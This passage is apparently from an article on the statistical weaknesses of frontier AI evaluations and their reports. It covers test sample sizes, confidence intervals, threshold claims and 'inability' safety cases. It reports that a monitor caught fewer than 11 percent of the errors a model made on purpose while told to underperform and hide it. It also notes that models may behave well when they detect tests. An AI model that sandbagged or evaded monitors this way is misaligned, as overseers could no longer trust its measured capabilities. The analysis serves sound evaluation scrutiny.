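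Other parts of the card are better than the portal report. The jailbreak results include a 95 percent interval for every percentage. For example, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the cybersecurity jailbreaks (88.4 to 94.4) and Luna refused 87.5 percent (83.8 to 90.5), so a reader can see that the difference may be due to chance. OpenAI also tested whether a second model could detect misbehavior from a model's actions and answers without seeing its written reasoning. In one of these tests, Astra seemed easier to monitor than Sol, but OpenAI found that the gap came largely from two missed cases and told readers not to treat it as an improvement. It also withheld results from some tests if they contained fewer than three cases of the behavior in question. This minimum is low, since catching three out of three cases shows only that the true detection rate is at least 37 percent, but the portal report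 had no minimum.

### Who pays for a weak test

Who is harmed by too few test runs depends on the decision rule. If a developer treats a model as dangerous unless the tests rule it out, too few runs burden the developer with safeguards that the model may not need. Anthropic applied this rule when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections. If the developer treats a model as safe until a score crosses a threshold, too few runs can expose the public to a dangerous model.

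In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it was "treating" its three models as High in biology and cybersecurity, which doesn't require proof that they reach that level. It also said that none of them "reach our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement", which is a claim that a level of capability is absent.

Suppose the threshold for the 41 research bugs were 80 percent. If OpenAI simply compared the score with the threshold, Astra's 32 fixes would put it just below, so it would not count as High. A model with a true rate of 85 percent would also score below the threshold 15 percent of the time. If OpenAI instead had to rule out a true rate of 80 percent with 95 percent confidence, a model could fix no more than 27 of the 41 bugs without counting as High, and Astra's 32 would be too many.

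Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic decides by formula. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how OpenAI compiles test results into a report for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, and decides by "holistic judgement" of all the evidence. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts and tools may reveal more. Scores just below a threshold therefore call for extra caution, since the confidence interval covers only luck and not the testers' failure to get the best out of the model. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't specify in advance exactly which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it requires a strong argument for safety instead.

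Evaluators can use judgment when test runs leave a question open. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its time-horizon estimates were too uncertain to support a decision. METR still concluded that Sol was not Critical in AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is evidence worth considering, but a conclusion that relies on it will be wrong when a model has jumped ahead of the trend, which is the case that matters most.

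Anthropic often argues by comparing a new model with an existing one. In July 2026, it introduced its risk findings for Claude Opus 5 by stating that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had already judged to be very low. It had written in May that Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Anthropic's most capable model, and it said much the same about Sonnet 5 in June.

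This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating expensive tests for every model, but statistically it is a reversed noninferiority claim, so it needs a margin by which the new model may be better. If two models both solve half of their tasks, showing with 95 percent confidence that the new one isn't more than 5 points better takes about 1,240 tasks per model for 80 percent power, or half that if both models are given the same tasks and their results correlate at 0.5. Comparing models "overall" is also a problem, because a new model can be equal on average but better at the one task that a terrorist needs.

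A mistake is less serious when the comparison suggests that a model is dangerous. In September, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "meet or exceed" the earlier Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. If that result was partly due to chance, Anthropic was too cautious. It also attributed part of its risk assessment to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cyber evaluations, so it treated doubt as a reason to assess its own models less favorably.

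### Arguing that a model lacks a capability

The most explicit version of the "not reached" argument is the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which AISI wrote with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power have used them for years. The template applies the idea to cyber attacks in three steps:

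1. Break the overall risk into specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, such as an amateur who uses the model to attack critical infrastructure.
2. Choose test tasks that stand in for each scenario, and justify the choice with expert opinion or baseline experiments.
3. Choose evaluations for those tasks, and explain why they are good enough, including why the model was unlikely to be holding back.

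The argument needs to cover only the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't manage those is very unlikely to manage harder ones. Testers can then concentrate on a few tasks, which reduces the number of runs needed. But this assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for models as for people. That order isn't always reliable, since Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the Cooling Tower range.

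The AI Security Institute considers the argument good for models with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in it should decrease as results approach the threshold. This is partly because it takes more runs to show that a model is below the threshold when its true success rate is close to it. Suppose the threshold is a 50 percent success rate, and testers want 80 percent power to show with 95 percent confidence that a model is below it. They need about 37 runs if the true rate is 30 percent, 153 if it is 40 percent and 617 if it is 45 percent.

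More runs address only that part. The institute says that the tasks may also not represent the real danger, the threshold may be in the wrong place, and the model may deliberately underperform. OpenAI found deliberate underperformance to be a practical concern. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes. AISI expects developers of stronger models to need further arguments, for example that safeguards would prevent misuse.

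### Guidance, schedules and critics

Official US guidance is general. Samadi cites the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also set the number of runs for Phase 1 of the portal tests. According to the framework, people may oversimplify metrics, game them or use them outside their intended setting, and developers should document the risks that remain after safeguards. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the institute's guidelines on misuse, which focus on how much risk a model adds beyond that posed by the tools an attacker already has. None of this advice sets a minimum like the nine runs that EPA requires for a smokestack monitor, so developers choose the number themselves, as the portal testers did.

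Developers have a fair case for small tests. Astra's first working browser attack took 29 hours, and adapting it to the official release took another 12. One genuine success was enough to show the capability, so repeating the attempt ten times would have added little. Time is also short before a release. AISI could not finish its tests of how well people could monitor Astra as an agent. Yet Apollo made at least 30,000 runs in three days, so a short schedule limits long and complicated tests much more than simple ones.

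The better argument is that many kinds of evidence agree. Astra beat Sol on hacking tests by OpenAI and by an outside company, which used different tasks, and it is unlikely that all of them were wrong in the same direction. Agreement is less reassuring for tests of good behavior, because a model that can detect tests may behave well in all of them.

Samadi says readers should be able to trace a claim back through the test, the comparison, the threshold and the remaining doubt. By that standard, the finding on AI self-improvement is the weakest in the Astra card, because the text omits the threshold. CSIS similarly asks for disclosure of the limitations of evaluation results, and recommends that agencies buying advanced AI systems require repeated testing.

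The critics' case is strongest for changes that require no new tests. OpenAI may not be able to find hundreds more suitable research bugs, since each of the 41 took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. But it already has the counts and already prints intervals for jailbreaks, so it could print the range of 62 to 89 percent and the threshold beside the score. Readers could then judge how close Astra came to the threshold.
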